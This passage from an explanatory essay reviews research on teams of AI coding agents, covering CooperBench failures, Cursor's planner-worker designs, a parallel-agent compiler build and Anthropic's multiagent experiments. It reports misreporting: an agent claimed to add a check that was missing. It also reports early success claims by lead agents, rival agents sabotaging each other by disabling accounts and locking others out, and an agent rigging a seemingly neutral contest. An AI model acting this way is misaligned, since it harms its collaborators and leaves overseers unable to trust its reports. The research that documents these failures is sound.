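The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, yet the last two columns of the table are almost the same. Messages did reduce the number of conflicting edits for most models. Pairs had conflicting edits 29.4% of the time when an agent stated a plan in its first message, and 51.5% when neither did. This fits the maze result about opening messages, although it is only a correlation. But the merging software could have fixed many of the conflicts that messages prevented.

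Agents also tended to agree on where to edit without agreeing on what the code should do. One pair carefully divided the lines of a file and still failed, because the agents never discussed the values their code should use.

To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

- **Wrong beliefs about the partner (42%).** One agent explained where it would insert its code, and its partner carried on as if that code would not exist.
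- **Broken commitments (32%).** An agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so. The check was missing from the merged program.
- **Failures to communicate (26%).** An agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no reply, so both went on with assumptions that might not match.

Fifty runs is a small sample, and the categories involve some judgement. Still, the most common failure is surprising, because the agent had the information it needed but acted as though it didn't.

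The pairs often struggled because the agents deferred too little. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which one agent warned that its partner would cause a conflict by adding certain lines that the first agent was also adding. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including those lines. Whereas Birch gave up a correct view too easily, the partner here dismissed a correct warning from the agent best placed to give it.

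Khatua and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible. Developers teach models to be wary of claims they can't check, which is sensible when a user may be misleading them. But an agent also can't check a partner's report about the partner's own copy of the code. The researchers did not test this idea, but it suggests that pasting the relevant code into messages could help, because the partner would then have something to check.

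### Roles nobody assigned

Some successful pairs organised themselves. In some of these, the agents agreed who would handle each part of the task, and both confirmed the split. In others, one agent led by setting out two complete plans for what both agents would do and letting its partner choose between them.

Khatua and colleagues describe these behaviours as unprompted, along with a third, in which agents divided a file into blocks of lines. But the instructions told agents to share their approach early and to divide files into separate line ranges, so only the division of roles and the negotiation clearly went beyond what the agents had been told to do. Both were rare, and neither can show whether the more capable agent tends to take the lead, since the two agents in each pair were equally capable.

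### Cursor's team of equals

A CooperBench feature takes about 50 lines of code. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes projects of a million lines at Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool. Cursor first gave all its agents equal status. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock let only one agent change the file at a time.

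Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and some changed the file without taking the lock at all. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three because most were waiting for the lock. Cursor then dropped the lock and let agents read the file freely, but rejected an update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so the project could go for long periods without progress.

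On a long project, every agent can choose a sensible task and the central problem can still go untouched. A short experiment would not have revealed this, because an agent that answers a single question can't leave the hard part to another agent.

### Planners, workers and a judge

Cursor's next system separated deciding what to do from doing it:

```
repeat:
    planners study the code and create tasks
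        (a planner can create sub-planners for parts of the project)
    each worker takes a task, completes it and submits the changes
    a judge decides whether another cycle is needed
```

Workers did not coordinate with each other or think about the whole project. According to Lin, this solved most of the coordination problems. Hundreds of agents then worked for nearly a week on a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code.

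A follow-up by Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, gives more detail on the versions Cursor tried:

| Version | Who set the tasks | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equal agents | Each agent chose its own | Waiting for the lock, avoiding hard tasks |
| Planner, executor, workers and judge | A planner wrote the plan and an executor gave out the work | The slowest worker held everyone up, and the plan couldn't adapt |
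| One continuous executor | The executor, which also reviewed and merged the work | It paused at random, did tasks itself and declared success too early |
| Planners and sub-planners | Each planner, for its own part of the project | A small, steady rate of errors, which Cursor accepts |

The executor in the third version had about ten jobs at once, and Lin concludes that it was overwhelmed. In the final version, planners write no code and don't know which worker takes a task. Workers don't talk to anyone while they work. When a worker finishes, it sends a report to the planner that requested the task, including any concerns and departures from the plan, so it can raise an objection only after doing the job. The design removes most of the occasions on which agents would have to defer, but doesn't make them any better at deferring.

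Cursor also removed two kinds of checking. The first was an "integrator" agent that reviewed and merged everybody's work, which left hundreds of workers waiting for it. Like the manager in the laptop-report experiment, it seems to have done more harm than good. The second was a rule that every change had to be free of errors. Under that rule, one small mistake stopped the whole team while many agents tried to fix it at once. Cursor now lets errors in and relies on other agents to fix them soon afterwards.

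Cursor was reporting on its own product, and neither post includes a controlled comparison. It changed the division of labour and the lines of authority at the same time, so the improvement may have come from either. Perhaps equal agents would have done well with a good list of tasks and no need to talk. The quality of the result is also uncertain, since Cursor never intended the browser for outside use and expected imperfections in its code. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, later had old and new versions of Cursor's system build the database program SQLite from scratch, and reported similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

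### A team without a leader that worked

A project at Anthropic suggests that large teams of agents may not need a leader. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. No agent directed the others, and they couldn't send each other messages. In two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux operating system.

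Carlini's agents also used locks. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file, named after the task, to the shared project. If two agents claimed the same task, git, the software that stores the project, forced the second to pick another. Each lock covered only one task, which probably explains why these agents spent less time waiting than Cursor's, whose locks covered a file that every agent needed.

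The team did well when the work came in separate pieces, such as hundreds of tests that each failed for a different reason. When the agents moved on to compiling Linux, a single large task, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by having an existing compiler handle most of the files, so that each agent faced different bugs in the rest. He also gave some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code. None of the agents led the team, but Carlini did some of a planner's work by dividing up the problem.

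### Do newer models work better as equals?

The best evidence on coding agents in shared projects comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026). Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, using a discussion forum and a shared code repository. Anthropic ran the experiment with five of its models and measured how many of the agents' proposed changes made it into the game and how much the agents worked on each other's files.

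Teams running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest of the five models, did badly, especially when they were large. Teams of 80 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively, but few were accepted, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. The newer models coordinated better as equals. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest, both shared files and got its changes accepted.

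Opus 4.6 failed to combine its work on a game but succeeded in writing Carlini's compiler, where it had separate tasks and reliable tests. This suggests that the structure of the work can matter as much as the model.

The game experiment also comes closer than Cursor's to testing hierarchy by itself. Some teams were told only to form groups and cooperate, some were given a list of groups to form, and some had a "CEO" who gave out the assignments. Anthropic reports that these differences in structure had little effect. But every team's game was bad, so any benefit from having a leader might not have shown up in the results.

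In a separate test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates, when the facts known to all four favoured the wrong one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running on other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. A single agent given all the facts was almost always right.

Newer models were also better at noticing an unreliable partner. A model chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The model was not warned about the lying, but it could notice when reports contradicted each other. As the rate of lying increased, Mythos 5 stayed around 85% accurate, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Detecting a liar is easier than judging who is more capable, but both require an agent to learn about its partners from what they say.

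Disputes between equals can still escalate to sabotage. Anthropic gave three agents the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, agents began to sabotage their rivals, for example by disabling their accounts. With the older models, most disputes ended by force or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of disputes ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out.

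In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents devised a contest to decide whose view would prevail, based on results instead of rank or persistence. They agreed that the fastest version would win, and the losers gave up their assignments. The contest was not perfectly fair, because the agent writing in Rust had looked for a test that seemed neutral but would favour Rust.

### Leaders by appointment

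The largest team described so far did have a leader. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Writing such a proof is a form of programming, and the agents submitted their work to one shared project. Anthropic made one agent the lead and told it to divide up the problem and assign the parts. The other 999 were told to expect work from the lead and to ask it about anything unclear. They recorded their claims, notes and finished work in a shared database.

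Anthropic had produced the first such proof in September with dozens of agents, a researcher directing them and a platform that tracked which parts were ready to work on. Any agent could split a problem into smaller ones. The first proof took 11 days. The new team used a third as much text and needed neither the researcher nor the platform. The lead agent doesn't account for all of this improvement, because the new team also ran on a newer model and started with 47 results from the earlier proof and a list of 60 statements to prove.

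Anthropic chose the lead before the work began, and its coding product works the same way. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the session a person opens stays the lead until it ends. It can't hand over the role, and no teammate can take it. The lead can assign tasks, or teammates can claim available ones. By default, teammates run on the lead's model, so the lead isn't assumed to be more capable.

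A fixed lead can still manage the team badly. Anthropic warns that the lead sometimes starts doing the tasks itself or decides too early that the team has finished. Cursor also found both faults in its executor. The lead can also have less authority than it appears to. A teammate may have to send the lead a plan for approval before coding, but the software approves the plan immediately, without the lead reviewing it.

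Other companies limit which agents can write code. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that the arrangements that work at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, let several agents contribute ideas but only one write the code. Teams in which many agents write at once had found little use by April 2026. *Introducing Projects*, by Lindh at Cursor, describes a product launched in September in which one coordinator delegates to thousands of agents.

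In all these systems, people judge which agent should lead. Lin found that GPT-5.2 was a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, although OpenAI had trained the latter specifically for coding, and Cursor now picks the model that suits each role. People base this judgement on watching the models do long, expensive work, which is better evidence than an agent can get from a partner's tone or job title. But the agents can't revise the choice if the leader turns out to be wrong for a particular problem.

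Appointment also works only within one chain of command. In *Cursor Projects is now multiplayer*, Khandelwal announced in November that several people can each direct a coordinator in the same project, with their agents communicating across the team. Two coordinators that disagree are in much the same position as Alder and Birch. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested recent models in four simulated settings where agents working for different people shared a resource. In all four, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone. Naming a leader and stating clear priorities helped when the agents shared a budget. For group food orders, it helped simply to stop agents from ordering until they had read their messages.
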